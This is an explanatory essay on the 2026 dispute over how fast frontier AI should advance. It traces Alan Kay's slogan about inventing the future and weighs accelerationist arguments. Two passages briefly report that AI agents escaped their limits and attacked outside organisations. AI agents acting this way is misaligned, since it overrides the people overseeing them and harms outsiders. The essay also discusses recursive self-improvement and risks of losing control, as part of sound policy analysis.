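# Speed or caution in building advanced AI, and the slogan that the best way to predict the future is to invent it

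## What the dispute is about

The dispute over the speed of AI development is about how fast companies should improve the most capable AI systems, and who should decide. The most capable systems at any given time are usually called frontier AI, and a small number of companies build them, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The argument took its present shape after OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT in 2022. Within months Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of the field, were publicly warning about where the technology might lead, and the investor Marc Andreessen was replying that AI would save the world. By the autumn of 2026 the US president, senators of both parties and most of the best-known heads of AI companies had taken a side, and some had changed sides. A slogan from computing, "the best way to predict the future is to invent it", fits the argument rather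 well, because people who repeat it treat the future as something people make, without specifying who should make it.

People who agree on how fast AI should advance often disagree about who should decide. On 30 November 2026 the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic each published an essay in favour of limits on AI's advance. According to Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas*, the proposals differ mainly in who would set the limits. OpenAI's relies on an agreement among laboratories, while Anthropic's relies on the law. Jack Dorsey, the former head of Twitter, opposes both kinds of limit if they leave today's leading companies in control of the most advanced AI, though he supports independent testing for dangerous capabilities, as The Indian Express reported.

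### Four answers

Accelerationists think advanced AI should be developed faster, or at least that nobody should deliberately slow it down. The most enthusiastic belong to effective accelerationism (e/acc), a movement that began online in 2022 and 2023 and treats faster technological progress, especially in AI, as a moral aim. They expect new medicines, higher living standards and machines that take over dangerous work, and want as few restrictions as possible.

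Pacing means deliberately slowing gains in capability so that safety work can catch up, without stopping development. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, called for it in September 2026, and his company has since applied it on a small scale. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reported that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks while its other research continued. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from a huge body of data.

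A pause is a temporary stop to training more capable systems. According to The Standard's *Doomers and boosters*, the physicist Max Tegmark organised an open letter in 2023 calling for a six-month pause, and thousands of people signed it, including Elon Musk. Amodei calls a pause "infeasible and undesirable". In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, written for the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, Lifland (2026) wants a pause as soon as possible. He would use the time to negotiate an international slowdown with China. He would resume training only if the talks failed, and then as slowly as the race allowed. Much of his disagreement with Amodei is about how long it takes to make AI safe. Lifland thinks that making the risk very small requires many years of slowdown, far longer than the American lead over China, so a slowdown in one country cannot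 be enough.

A moratorium is an open-ended ban on developing AI beyond a set capability, which ends only when stated conditions hold. David Krueger, who teaches machine learning at the University of Montreal, told The Indian Express that regulation would not do and that the world needs an immediate, indefinite and international moratorium on frontier AI. People use the words loosely. Semafor's *The AI factions of Silicon Valley* (2023) called Tegmark's six months a moratorium, and Senator Bernie Sanders calls for a "pause" that would last until scientists have established clear safety rules, which could take any length of time. (He also wants a permanent ban on superintelligence, and that goes further than a moratorium.)

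### The camps

In September 2026 several news organisations tried to map the positions in this debate, and all of them found more than two camps. NPR, the American public broadcaster, did so in a guide that Texas Public Radio ran as *The AI safety debate is confusing*. The guide lists the effective accelerationists alongside a "tech right" that shares their enthusiasm and also wants American dominance over China. A populist right worries about jobs, children and the power of technology companies, while "safetyists" fear that autonomous machines could kill on a vast scale. The effective altruism movement began with global poverty and now funds a good deal of work on AI risk. An AI ethics camp wants attention on harm that is already happening, such as biased hiring software, and some of its members regard talk of extinction as a distraction. This camp is hard to place on a scale from fast to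 slow. Another group sees AI as a normal technology and rejects both the utopian and the doomsday stories.

The New York Times sorted individuals instead, in a survey that appeared in India as Business Standard's *How AI risks are deepening divisions across Silicon Valley and Washington*. It lists Amodei under "slow down". It puts Andreessen, Donald Trump's adviser David Sacks and Jensen Huang of Nvidia, whose chips most AI companies use, under "speed up". Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Satya Nadella of Microsoft are in the middle. Only Musk and Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, are listed under "shifted".

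Such groupings quickly go out of date. NPR counted Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, among the significant figures of the tech right because he co-founded a political fund that campaigns against supporters of regulation. Two months later, he and Altman signed the OpenAI essay in favour of limits on superintelligence. People who agree on the pace of AI development can also want opposite things on other questions. Sanders, a socialist, and Steve Bannon, once Trump's strategist, appeared at the same conference in September to demand restrictions on AI, but Sanders wanted a treaty with China, while Bannon wanted to cut China off from American AI technology altogether.

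The camps also overlap because a person can want existing models used widely in hospitals and offices but want little training of stronger ones. Nadella promotes wide adoption of AI in industry and also backs "deliberate pacing" at the frontier. Huang is impatient with regulators but says that a company should slow down if it believes its own systems are becoming uncontrollable. Altman wrote, "I love technology, and I love technological acceleration, but I love people more," in a post that NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) reproduces. Rao (2026) uses the motto "Slow AI is smooth AI, smooth AI is fast AI" in *The Accelerationist Case for Frontier Pacing* to argue that caution serves speed.

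### The terms of the argument

Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual work. A program that beats every grandmaster at chess falls well short, because it would also have to outdo people such as the best chemists, lawyers and generals at their work.

Alignment means making an AI system pursue the goals its developers intend. A cleaning robot told to leave no visible dirt is misaligned if it sweeps the dirt under the carpet, even though it has followed its instruction. The Public's Radio's *As AI advances, doomers warn the superintelligence apocalypse is nigh* puts the worry about stronger systems roughly this way: if companies build something smarter than people, how do they keep it on people's side? Altman and Brockman add that alignment might not be enough, because even a perfectly aligned system could grow so far beyond human understanding that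 people lose control of it.

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. An asteroid large enough to wipe out humanity is an example. A war that kills millions does not count if humanity recovers.

The hazard rate is the chance per month or year that a harm happens, given that it has not happened yet. Even a low rate can add up to a large chance of harm over time. With a hazard of 1 percent a month, the chance of getting through a year unharmed is 0.99 to the twelfth power, or about 0.89, which leaves an 11 percent chance of harm. Over five years at the same rate, the chance of harm is about 45 percent. Musk's estimate that AI has a 10 to 20 percent chance of "going bad" is an overall probability with no time period attached.

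To calculate expected value, one multiplies the value of each possible outcome by its probability and adds the results. A one-in-a-thousand chance of a million deaths therefore has the same expected loss as 1,000 certain deaths. Some people do not accept this calculation as a guide to policy when the probability is a guess and everyone could die. Shyam Sankar, the chief technology officer of the software company Palantir, complains that parts of the AI-safety movement let a hypothetical catastrophe outweigh harms that people suffer today.

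Recursive self-improvement is AI speeding up AI research. In *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, Rodriguez describes a loop in which a company hands much of its coding and experiments to its model, so the next, stronger model arrives sooner. That model does even more of the work, which speeds up the one after it. Each round leaves less time to check that the new model is safe. Some writers use the term only for the extreme case, in which an AI system designs its successor with no human involved. Amodei treats it as a spectrum, with mundane uses such as having a model write code that filters data at one end. He thinks full recursive self-improvement has not happened but could be near.

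The best evidence on how far things have moved along that spectrum comes from one company, Anthropic. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, spent eleven weeks between August and October 2026 studying Anthropic's internal data and talking to its staff. Scores of Anthropic's models on the company's own capability index had been rising 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR ruled out faster growth in computing power as the cause and guessed that AI accounts for about 80 percent of the current acceleration. These numbers are uncertain. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, points out that the estimate runs from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, that it drops to 1.4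 when other laboratories' models are included, and that much of the evidence concerns tasks with clear answers. METR also disclosed, in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Employees with access to the strongest internal model estimated that they were about twelve times as productive as they would be without AI. If they are even roughly right, most of that gain does not carry over into faster improvement of the models.

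Anthropic's policy sets a threshold at the point where AI makes its progress twice as fast. The company said in its stock-market filing that it "may imminently meet" that threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the study, thinks the evidence shows that it already has (*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, 2026). Crossing the threshold does not by itself mean that the models are dangerous. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that the mid-July models had crossed it, but agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from those models was low.

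Sceptics doubt that the loop will run away. Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* collects their arguments. The writer Ramez Naam argues that AI automates only short pieces of research and that each gain in capability adds less speed than the last. Luis Garicano and Alex Imas estimate from an economic model that new ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find. Naam also wrote in September that progress showed no sign yet of accelerating. METR's later figures, if they hold up, count against that claim, but diminishing returns could still slow the loop.

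### AI in late 2026

The newest models in mid-November 2026 included Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and Google's Neon (Mowshowitz, *AI #195*, 2026). According to Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, models took four years to go from barely writing a coherent line of code to writing most of the code at major AI companies. On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof, found with Claude's help, of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic's Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that specialists in computer-checked mathematics certified the proof a day later. The Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million dollars for a solution but will not consider a prize until at least two years after publication, according to International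 Business Times' *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Prove Riemann Hypothesis*. The question of speed had already become urgent over the summer, when companies disclosed that AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) had escaped their limits and attacked outside organisations. In September Jacob Coxon, a researcher, resigned from Anthropic and accused it and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives", and within days Amodei published his call to slow down.

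### Where the sides part

The oldest disagreement is over how much harm a delay would do. If AI will bring new medicines, people will die in every month that those medicines are delayed, and accelerationists hold anyone who asks for a pause responsible for those deaths. Supporters of a pause want that time to learn how to build a dangerous machine safely, and they think the medicines can still be developed afterwards.

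Coxon's "our" raises another dispute, over who bears the risk. A catastrophe would affect people who never worked for an AI company, bought its shares or had any say in its plans. Opponents of regulation reply that restrictions affect outsiders too. Garry Tan, who runs the start-up incubator Y Combinator, argues that safety rules impose costs that large firms can afford but small ones cannot.

Competition divides even people who agree about the danger. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei as writing that American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models. With leads that short, a company or country that slows down alone may do no more than let a rival take the lead. Trump concludes that America should not slow down at all, while Lifland concludes that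 it needs a deal with China.

The two sides also disagree about how to find out what is dangerous. In 2019 OpenAI withheld the largest version of GPT-2, an early language model, for fear that it would be used for spam and propaganda. About nine months later it released the full model and reported "no strong evidence of misuse". Critics have since cited the episode as a sign that laboratories give too much weight to worst cases, and it fits the view that people learn what a technology does by using it and correcting what goes wrong. But current models can operate software and coordinate with other agents, which GPT-2 could not, and the two sides still dispute whether these models, or the next generation, could make a mistake too large to correct.

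## Where the slogan comes from and what it can mean

The slogan comes from Dennis Gabor and Alan Kay, who disagreed about whether anyone can predict the future. Gabor, a Hungarian-British physicist who later won a Nobel Prize for inventing holography, published *Inventing the Future* in 1963. In a passage reproduced by Quote Investigator, a website that traces sayings to their earliest known use, he wrote that reasoning, even with the help of computers, can only map the "probability space", the range of futures that look possible today. In his view, inventions make forecasting harder because they keep widening that range, "for good or for evil". He added, "The future cannot be predicted, but futures can be invented." Kay, an American computer scientist, later turned invention into a method of prediction: "The best way to predict the future is to invent it." He was thinking of the inventor,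 who knows what he is about to make.

Gabor's sentence changed almost at once. In March 1963 Nigel Calder reviewed the book for *New Scientist* and summed it up as "we cannot predict the future, but we can invent it". His version replaced Gabor's several futures with one and added a "we". Orville Freeman, the American secretary of agriculture, credited Calder's wording to Gabor in 1968, and the ecologist Garrett Hardin used it three times in a 1970 essay.

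### Documents and memories

Kay's sentence is harder to date. He worked at PARC, the research centre that the copier company Xerox opened in Palo Alto in 1970. In a history of his programming language Smalltalk, Kay recalled an argument with Don Pendery, Xerox's head planner, who kept asking about trends and how the company could "defend against" the future. Kay lost patience, told him that the best way to predict the future was to invent it, and added, "Don't worry about what all those other people might do." In an earlier account, which *Stanford Engineering* printed in 1989, Kay made the remark to visiting executives. In a 1998 email he placed it at a meeting with Xerox planners in 1971.

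Written evidence supports Kay's account of the argument, but not that he used the slogan at the time. *PARC Papers for Pendery and Planning Purposes* (Damouth, Urbach and colleagues, 1971), dated 11 June 1971, is a set of forecasts written for the planner, including an essay by Kay. Kay says that his quarrel with Pendery led to the collection. Bonnie MacBird, who worked on the film *Tron* and later married Kay, told Quote Investigator that a number of people at PARC heard him say the sentence at the time. The earliest printed example the site found is in the magazine *InfoWorld* of 26 April 1982, where the reporter called it the PARC researchers' maxim. The 1971 date therefore rests on the memories of Kay and others, whereas Gabor's rests on a book. Kay was certainly using the line in public by the summer of 1982, because it opens the notes in Krishna's *Alan Kay's talk at Creative Think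 seminar, July 20, 1982*.

People soon credited the slogan to others. In 1986, four years after Kay's wording reached print, an author credited a version with "create" to the management writer Peter Drucker. A former student later recalled Drucker saying something similar in class, so he may well have used the idea, but nothing shows that he came up with Kay's sentence. The evidence for Abraham Lincoln is much weaker. Quote Investigator's earliest example is from 2008, when the American commissioner of Social Security quoted him, and the site found no support for the attribution. According to *The best way to predict the future is to design it*, there is also no evidence that the designer Buckminster Fuller said the version credited to him. The headline of TechRadar's *The best way to predict the future is to invent it* attributes Kay's words to Gabor, although the article quotes what Gabor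 actually wrote.

### Kay's revisions

Kay later turned the slogan into a question and added "Or to Prevent It?" in the title of a lecture at a computing conference in Los Angeles, *Is the Best Way to Predict the Future to Invent It?* (Kay, 1998). His abstract was about people who prevent the future by standing in an inventor's way, rather than about the dangers of technology. He complained that people repeatedly reject useful new ideas, then accept them grudgingly after attempts to make them look like old ones. He was still using the title in 2006. According to a listener's report, *Alan Kay* (2006), he said that the next five years of computing were easy to predict because every force in the field was working to keep it the same.

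By 2018 Kay's worry had changed. He gave a lecture at the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the American medical research agency, and NIH's *The Best Way to Predict the Future is to Create It* (2018) shows that his title continued, "But Is It Already Too Late?" A listener's summary, *Notes on Alan Kay's "The Best Way to Predict the Future"* (2020), records that he asked whether anyone had specified a healthy future, and what "healthy" would mean. He now said the best way to predict the future was "to invent the children who will invent it". O'Reilly's *Four short links* (2019) quotes him calling much of what computing had produced "inverse vandalism", meaning making things just because you can.

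In *A Personal Computer for Children of All Ages*, Kay (1972) was already making fun of the habit of treating social ills with technology, even as he described a machine he badly wanted to build. His 2018 remarks therefore shouldn't be read as those of an enthusiast who lost his nerve in old age. He was asking people to think harder about what they make, which is different from asking them to make it more slowly.

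### Four claims in one sentence

Kay explained the slogan in a 1983 article on educational technology. He wrote that it is true because we can shape the future and "we're not helpless". He said new technology will probably work if it does not break too many of Newton's laws, and concluded, "We should decide what we want and then make it happen."

The slogan combines four claims: that the future is not fixed; that makers know more about the future than forecasters do, because makers control the outcome; that people should therefore build; and that "we" are the ones who decide. Each claim needs its own argument, and some of these arguments are much better than others.

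The claim that the future is not fixed is the easiest to accept, because it does not depend on any theory of free will. It requires only that some of what happens in 2040 depends on what people do before then, which even a strict determinist can grant.

In the preface to *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957), the philosopher Karl Popper made the related argument that nobody can predict the course of history, at least where it depends on new knowledge. He reasoned that history depends heavily on what people come to know, and that nobody can predict this by scientific methods, because anyone who could state tomorrow's discovery today would already have made it. Alasdair MacIntyre illustrates this last point in *After Virtue* (1981) with somebody in the Stone Age who predicts the invention of the wheel. When a listener asks what a wheel is, the person has to describe one, and in doing so invents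 it.

Popper's argument works against anyone who claims to know the content of a future discovery, but it is weaker against someone who predicts only that somebody will solve a problem. For example, in his 1971 essay for Pendery, Kay expected the minimum acceptable display of 1980 to be flat and portable, weigh less than ten pounds and show about a million dots. He thought the best candidate was a small laser that scanned an image onto a light-sensitive surface, and he rated liquid crystals lower because they were slow or used a lot of power. Portable computers eventually got flat screens of roughly that quality, well after 1980 and mostly with liquid crystals, so Kay had foreseen the performance without knowing which invention would provide it.

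Popper's argument also does not settle whether the future is fixed, because an outcome can be fixed before anyone knows it, as the answer to a long sum is. The argument supports Kay in that it helps explain why a planner who studies trends will miss what matters most. But it also applies to inventors, who cannot know what other inventors will discover or what they themselves will learn next year.

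### Knowing by deciding

A forecaster still differs from a person who is about to act. Elizabeth Anscombe, in *Intention* (1957), imagined a man going round town with a shopping list while a detective follows him and writes down what he buys. If the basket does not match the detective's record, the record is wrong, but if it does not match the shopping list, the mistake is in what the man did. The man knows he is going to buy butter because he has decided to, not because he has studied his own habits. Anscombe called this practical knowledge.

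In *Decision, Intention and Certainty* (1958), Stuart Hampshire and H. L. A. Hart argued that while a woman is still making up her mind, she cannot also be certain from the evidence what she will choose, and once she has decided, she does not need the evidence. If she looks at her record and announces that she will probably skip the gym again, she is talking about herself as an onlooker would, and she has not really decided to go. On this view, Kay had some reason to be annoyed, because Pendery was asking people who were about to build a computer to predict from trends what computers would be like.

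However, practical knowledge doesn't extend far. The shopper comes home without butter if the shop has none. Donald Davidson, another philosopher of action, described a man who presses hard on the page because he intends to make ten carbon copies. He may be making all ten without knowing whether the last is legible. In both cases the person knows what he is trying to do, but the result depends on things he has not decided.

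Kay's favourite case against forecasters has the same limit. As he told it in 1989, the small company that became Xerox offered its plain-paper copier to IBM in 1956 in return for a small royalty. IBM's consultants spent eighteen months studying the offer and concluded that there was no market, because offices made too few copies and each one would cost more than ten times as much as with the existing process. They had measured demand before the machine that would create it existed. Kay is right that this was a bad forecast, but the makers were willing to give up the machine for a small royalty, so they presumably did not know what it would earn either.

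He also remembered showing a Xerox executive an early version of overlapping windows and saying that the idea had only a 20 percent chance of success. The executive replied, "Boy, that's great, but just make sure it works." If an inventor's ideas each have a one in five chance and he predicts that every one will succeed, he will be wrong four times out of five. The slogan sounds truer than it is because people mostly quote it about inventions that worked.

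### The Alto

People most often quote the slogan about the Alto, a personal computer that PARC built in 1973. It had a mouse, a network connection and a screen that could show any image, and it appeared eleven years before Apple's Macintosh. Kay (2017) gives the Alto as his example of the slogan in *How to invent the future (part 1)*, a lecture to start-up founders that Sam Altman introduced. Nobody had seen such a machine before, and once PARC had built some, people could see that it was possible.

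Xerox's planners did worse. Kay (1978), in *a brief summary of my thoughts about Xerox's future in the info-biz*, complained that none of the main ideas behind PARC's computers entered a long-range plan until somebody had invented and built them. The Alto got into a short-range plan only after it had been running for six months.

But the builders also made forecasts. Butler Lampson helped to design the Alto and its software, and Lampson (1988) explained that PARC thought it important to predict how hardware would develop and to start on a system five to ten years before anyone could sell it. In 1974 an Alto would have cost $40,000. By 1984 a personal computer with four times the memory and disk storage, but half the display, cost about $3,500. *A discussion of the origins of PARC's Alto system* reports that the engineer Chuck Thacker correctly predicted that the Alto's memory, which cost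 $7,000 in 1972, would cost $35 by the early 1980s. PARC had no control over this two-hundredfold fall. The researchers extrapolated a trend, as Pendery wanted to, and their case for building expensive machines early depended on being right. Kay later made this part of his method. Insurance Thought Leadership's *7 Steps for Inventing the Future* lists applying favourable exponential trends as the second step, before forming a vision.

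PARC foresaw the form of personal computing very well. In a 1978 memo, Kay predicted that in the 1990s there would be millions of notebook-sized computers with flat screens and links to global "information utilities", through which people would exchange data, ideas and daily chit-chat. The editors who reprinted *Personal Dynamic Media* (Kay and Goldberg, 1977) called its account of notebook computing strikingly accurate.

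The same memo is much less reliable about business. Kay thought that manufacturers would give most of the machines away and earn their money from content, and that Xerox had "an excellent chance" if it took software seriously. In his 2017 lecture he put the return on PARC's inventions at about $35 trillion, most of which went to other companies. He disputes the common story that Xerox earned nothing, saying that the laser printer brought in billions and repaid the company's whole investment in PARC about 250 times. These are his own round numbers. Even if they are right, Xerox profited from the laser printer and did not lead the computer business as he had planned.

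PARC's researchers also overlooked the spreadsheet, which became one of the main reasons offices bought personal computers. Lampson says this was because the laboratory had almost no use for one, apart from annual budgets and purchase orders. PARC had a rule that designers should use their own systems, which he thought improved their designs. It also meant that they were best at foreseeing uses they had themselves.

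They knew even less about what networked computers would do to society, though they saw that it was a question. In the papers for Pendery, the essay on telephone exchanges describes privacy as a problem with satisfactory technical solutions, like a lock and key. It says that deciding who should have access to what information is harder and has "enormous impact to society", but its immediate concern is that a slow answer might hold the technology back. Building the Alto did not settle who should have access. Elon University's *It's hard to change information in books* quotes Kay's 1994 warning that putting everything online, under the control of people who were not quite trustworthy, "gives us 1984".

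PARC controlled the Alto but not what other people later made of it, and even the parts that Kay had designed with a purpose turned out differently. He wanted people to be able to edit whatever they could read, but in 2017 he complained that the web is far better suited to consuming material than to creating it.

### Who "we" are

In the fullest version of Kay's remark, the people who invent the future are "Really smart people with reasonable funding". At PARC, these were a few dozen researchers and the people at Xerox who approved their funding, and the two groups often disagreed. In May 1972 an executive refused Kay the resources for a small computer. The Alto, a later machine, began at the end of that year as what Kay called a "bootleg project", and he later wrote that he shuddered to think how close it came to not happening.

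At the same time, Hewlett-Packard brought out the 21MX, a personal computer that looked like the Alto and cost $20,000, less than Xerox was paying just to have Altos built. Kay wrote in a memo that it was two to five times less efficient on many important tasks because its designers had copied habits from older machines. Each company knew what it was making, but neither knew what would eventually come of their work combined with that of Apple and Microsoft and the choices of millions of customers, and no one chose that outcome as a whole. Kay's advice to ignore "all those other people" makes sense for a laboratory choosing a research project, but it is bad advice for anyone who wants to know what several competing AI laboratories will produce between them.

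"We" can also mean everyone the invention affects. In 2023 the Computer History Museum in California held an event for the Alto's fiftieth anniversary that ended with a discussion of AI. The museum's report, *From Alto to AI* (2023), opens with Kay's slogan. Ilya Sutskever, then chief scientist of OpenAI, told the audience that developers can put many guardrails on their systems, but that the world also needs well-chosen rules and collective choices. Both meanings of "we" are common and easily confused, so "we can invent the future", which is true of a well-funded laboratory, can sound like a statement about humanity's power over its own fate.

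### From being able to build to having to build

Even if an inventor knew exactly what would follow from an invention, that would be a reason to build it only if the result were worth having, and Gabor's "for good or for evil" leaves this open. Wanting a predictable future is not a reason to build it either, because preventing an invention would often make the future more predictable. Kay made this point in 2018 when he joked that "the easiest way to predict the future is to prevent it". A manager who cancels a project knows that the company will not build it, and this is the same kind of knowledge that Anscombe's shopper has about the butter.

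Deciding not to build a technology also shapes the future, but the people who decide this don't fully control the result. IBM turned down the copier, and Xerox brought it to market. Similarly, a company that refuses to train a dangerous AI system controls only its own decision, and its competitors may still choose to train one.

A better argument for building is that it helps people learn. Lampson (1972), in *Why Alto*, asked for between ten and thirty machines partly to test PARC's theories about cheap personal computers, and wrote, "If they are wrong, we can find out why." Thirty machines at about $10,500 each came to $315,000. If the theories had failed, Xerox would have spent that money on disappointing computers. This argument is good when mistakes do little harm and affect only the organization that makes them. The two sides in the AI dispute disagree about whether that is true of frontier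 models.

None of these arguments is about pace. Kay counts twelve to fourteen years of research behind the Alto, most of it publicly funded work done before PARC existed, and he thought that a technology needs another ten to twenty years to get from the laboratory into everyday life. Accelerationists who use the slogan to argue for speed therefore need a further premise, such as that people will die if AI is delayed or that a rival will get there first. The slogan is a good answer to anyone who thinks that the future simply happens to people. But a diplomat who drafts a treaty to slow AI down is also trying to shape the future, so she can quote Kay as fairly as an accelerationist can.

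## The case for speed

Accelerationists supply that further premise in several ways, and they don't all accept one another's arguments. Market optimists such as Marc Andreessen think that technology and free markets have made people richer and healthier, and will keep doing so if governments don't interfere. Followers of effective accelerationism (e/acc) mostly agree, and some add a theory about the direction of nature. Others want speed mainly to keep America ahead of China. Some heads of large companies oppose an industry-wide slowdown without holding any such philosophy. These groups often want the same policy, but an objection that refutes one group's argument may not apply to the others.

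### Lives lost to delay

In *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, Andreessen (2023) argues that economic growth can come only from more people, more use of natural resources or better technology. Populations in developed countries are shrinking and resources are limited, so he concludes that only technology can keep growth going. He had applied the idea to AI four months earlier in *Why AI Will Save the World*, an essay for his investment firm, a16z, where he wrote that human intelligence had lifted people out of subsistence farming and that AI could add to that intelligence in every field.

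In the two essays, Andreessen argues that technology has produced most of the past gains in health and income, and that AI will bring more, including new cures and protection against pandemics and car crashes. If AI arrives later, he argues, people will die whom it would have saved. He calls such deaths "a form of murder".

Andreessen offers nuclear power as an example of the harm caution can do. In 1973 President Nixon called for 1,000 nuclear plants by 2000, and America never built them. Andreessen blames the precautionary principle, a family of rules that can justify acting against a serious threat before anyone has proved the harm. He also cites the economist William Nordhaus, who found that the creators of a technology capture only about 2 percent of its value. If that is right, when a rule stops a company from innovating, most of the loss falls on people outside the company. But a company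 that captures so little of the benefit may also bear little of the harm.

Technology's average record is weak evidence about a harm that nobody can undo. People recovered from every earlier technological disaster, and often learned from it, but the record could not include an extinction because nobody would have survived to write it. If ten great inventions had each carried a 1 percent risk of extinction, the chance of surviving all ten would still have been about 90 percent, so a clean record does little to rule out a risk of that size. Gary Marcus, a fellow optimist who has founded two AI companies, criticizes Andreessen in *Anyone catch Marc Andreessen's "Techno-Optimist" Manifesto?* He thinks that reaching the good outcome requires work on the risks, and that Andreessen treats the people who point them out as enemies.

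Andreessen replies that this particular risk is imaginary. In the a16z essay he says that AI has no goals and will no more come alive than a toaster will. He asks people who fear it what evidence would convince them that they are wrong, and anyone who predicts catastrophe should be able to answer. But later events have weakened his claim about goals. The agents that escaped their limits and attacked outside organisations in 2026 were not alive. A system can do great damage while pursuing a task, whether or not it wants anything in the way an animal does.

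If Andreessen gives up the claim that the risk is zero, he has to weigh the lives that earlier medicine would save against any increase in the chance that everyone dies. Calling delay murder doesn't help, because someone who thinks haste is dangerous can also call the deaths it would cause murder.

Andreessen is similarly confident about jobs. He argues that when machines make goods cheaper, people spend the money they save on other things, which creates new work. He adds that comparative advantage, the principle that even someone who is best at everything gains by buying most things from others, guarantees high employment at any level of technology. A writer for NonZero Newsletter answers that technology does take jobs and lower wages in the short run, and that the long run could take a very long time to arrive if the disruption is large enough. Comparative advantage also doesn't guarantee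 that the remaining work will pay well. If a machine can do a job for less than a person needs to live on, the person could still find work but might not earn enough from it.

### Innovation without permission

Andreessen's argument depends on knowing that AI will help. The philosopher Max More put greater weight on what people learn by trying things. He chaired the Extropy Institute, which campaigned for technological progress, and after a conference in 2004 he wrote *The Proactionary Principle* (2005) to propose a replacement for the precautionary principle. He argued that the freedom to innovate should be protected, that the harm restrictions do should be counted, and that whoever proposes a restriction should bear the burden of proof.

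More thought that people who demand precaution assume restrictions do no harm. His examples include pesticides, where he thought a ban might increase cancer rates, and chlorinated water, which he thought the precautionary principle would have prevented. His own procedure is more demanding than a simple right to build. A decision-maker has to:

- compare all reasonable options, including doing nothing, and estimate what people would lose by abandoning the technology;
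- treat natural and technological risks on the same basis;
- consider a restriction only if the harm is both reasonably likely and severe, and keep the restriction in proportion;
- set a time to look at the decision again.

Adam Thierer, a policy analyst formerly at the Mercatus Center, a free-market research institute, calls his case for speed "permissionless innovation". In *Permissionless Innovation*, he predicts that requiring prior approval would bring fewer services, higher prices and slower growth. In his 2020 book *Evasive Entrepreneurs*, quoted in Cafe Hayek's *Quotation of the Day* (2025), he compares innovators to defendants, who are innocent until proven guilty. He says innovators should be free to experiment unless people can agree on a compelling reason to rule out trial and error. He told the Manhattan Institute that policy built around worst-case scenarios will never produce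 the best outcomes, and that society can deal with problems as they arise.

Supporters of both positions argue roughly that people find out what a technology is good for mainly by using it, so requiring proof of safety first means requiring knowledge that only use can provide. They add that people can usually correct mistakes along the way, but never get the benefits of a forbidden invention. They conclude that the law should permit new technology by default.

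The history of the Alto supports the first step, since even the people who built it failed to foresee the spreadsheet. The argument's weak point is its assumption that people can correct their mistakes, a difficulty More recognized. He told decision-makers to put irreversible harms before temporary ones, but also immediate threats before distant ones and proven threats before hypothetical ones. Extinction caused by AI would be irreversible, but when he was writing it was also distant and hypothetical. In a near-final draft that November, More (2005) listed immediacy and proof ahead of irreversibility, but he did not say how to weigh them against one another.

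Thierer allows restrictions for a compelling reason, and More allows them for a harm that is likely and severe, so a defender can argue that anyone who wants to restrict AI only has to make the case. This is a good reply where evidence is easy to get. But neither side can prove much about a frontier AI system that nobody has built yet, and when evidence is scarce, whoever has the burden of proof loses. The default then decides the question, so it needs its own justification. Courts presume innocence because most people think it is worse to convict an innocent person than to let a guilty one go. To justify a similar presumption for technology, blocking a good invention would have to be worse than allowing a bad one. That seems right for a new kind of phone or delivery service, but it is much less clear for something that might kill everyone.

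### The direction of nature

Some of More's circle recognised their own ideas in e/acc. Turing Church's *Effective accelerationism (e/acc) is good* says the movement is about everything the extropians used to discuss on their mailing lists, from biotechnology to settling space. According to The New Atlantis' *Tech Strikes Back*, a Twitter user called Beff Jezos announced e/acc in May 2022, in a post he later admitted was partly a joke. *Forbes* later identified him as Guillaume Verdon, a Canadian quantum computing engineer. The name e/acc is a jab at effective altruism.

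Beff Jezos and bayeslord (2022), the second also a pseudonym, published the movement's most ambitious argument in *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*. It has four steps:

1. Matter tends to rearrange itself so that it captures more usable energy and turns it into entropy, or disorder. The notes take this idea, dissipative adaptation, from the physicist Jeremy England.
2. Life, intelligence and capitalism are successively more powerful forms of this process.
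3. The universe therefore favours larger and more intelligent civilisations, which find and use more energy.
4. People should follow this "will of the universe" and speed the process up, above all by building AI.

The physics is less certain than the notes suggest. Dodds, in *Inside the political split between AI designers that could decide our future*, describes England's theory as contested. Truthdig's *‘Effective Accelerationism’ and the Pursuit of Cosmic Utopia* points out that England does not extend it to companies or economies. The notes also base it on work by the physicists Christopher Jarzynski and Gavin Crooks. In Crooks's relation, the ratio of the probability of a process to that of the same process running backwards is e^(ΔS/k), where ΔS is the entropy produced and k is a constant. Changes that produce a lot of entropy are therefore very hard to reverse. But the relation does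 not rank all futures by how much entropy they produce, so it gives no reason to think that a galactic civilisation is more likely than a dead planet.

Even if the physics were right, it would not follow that what nature tends towards is good. One reader commented on the notes with a story about a doctor who refuses to treat a woman's cancer because it is the will of the universe that her nutrients return to the soil. The doctor may be right that nutrients return to the soil, but that is not a reason to let her die.

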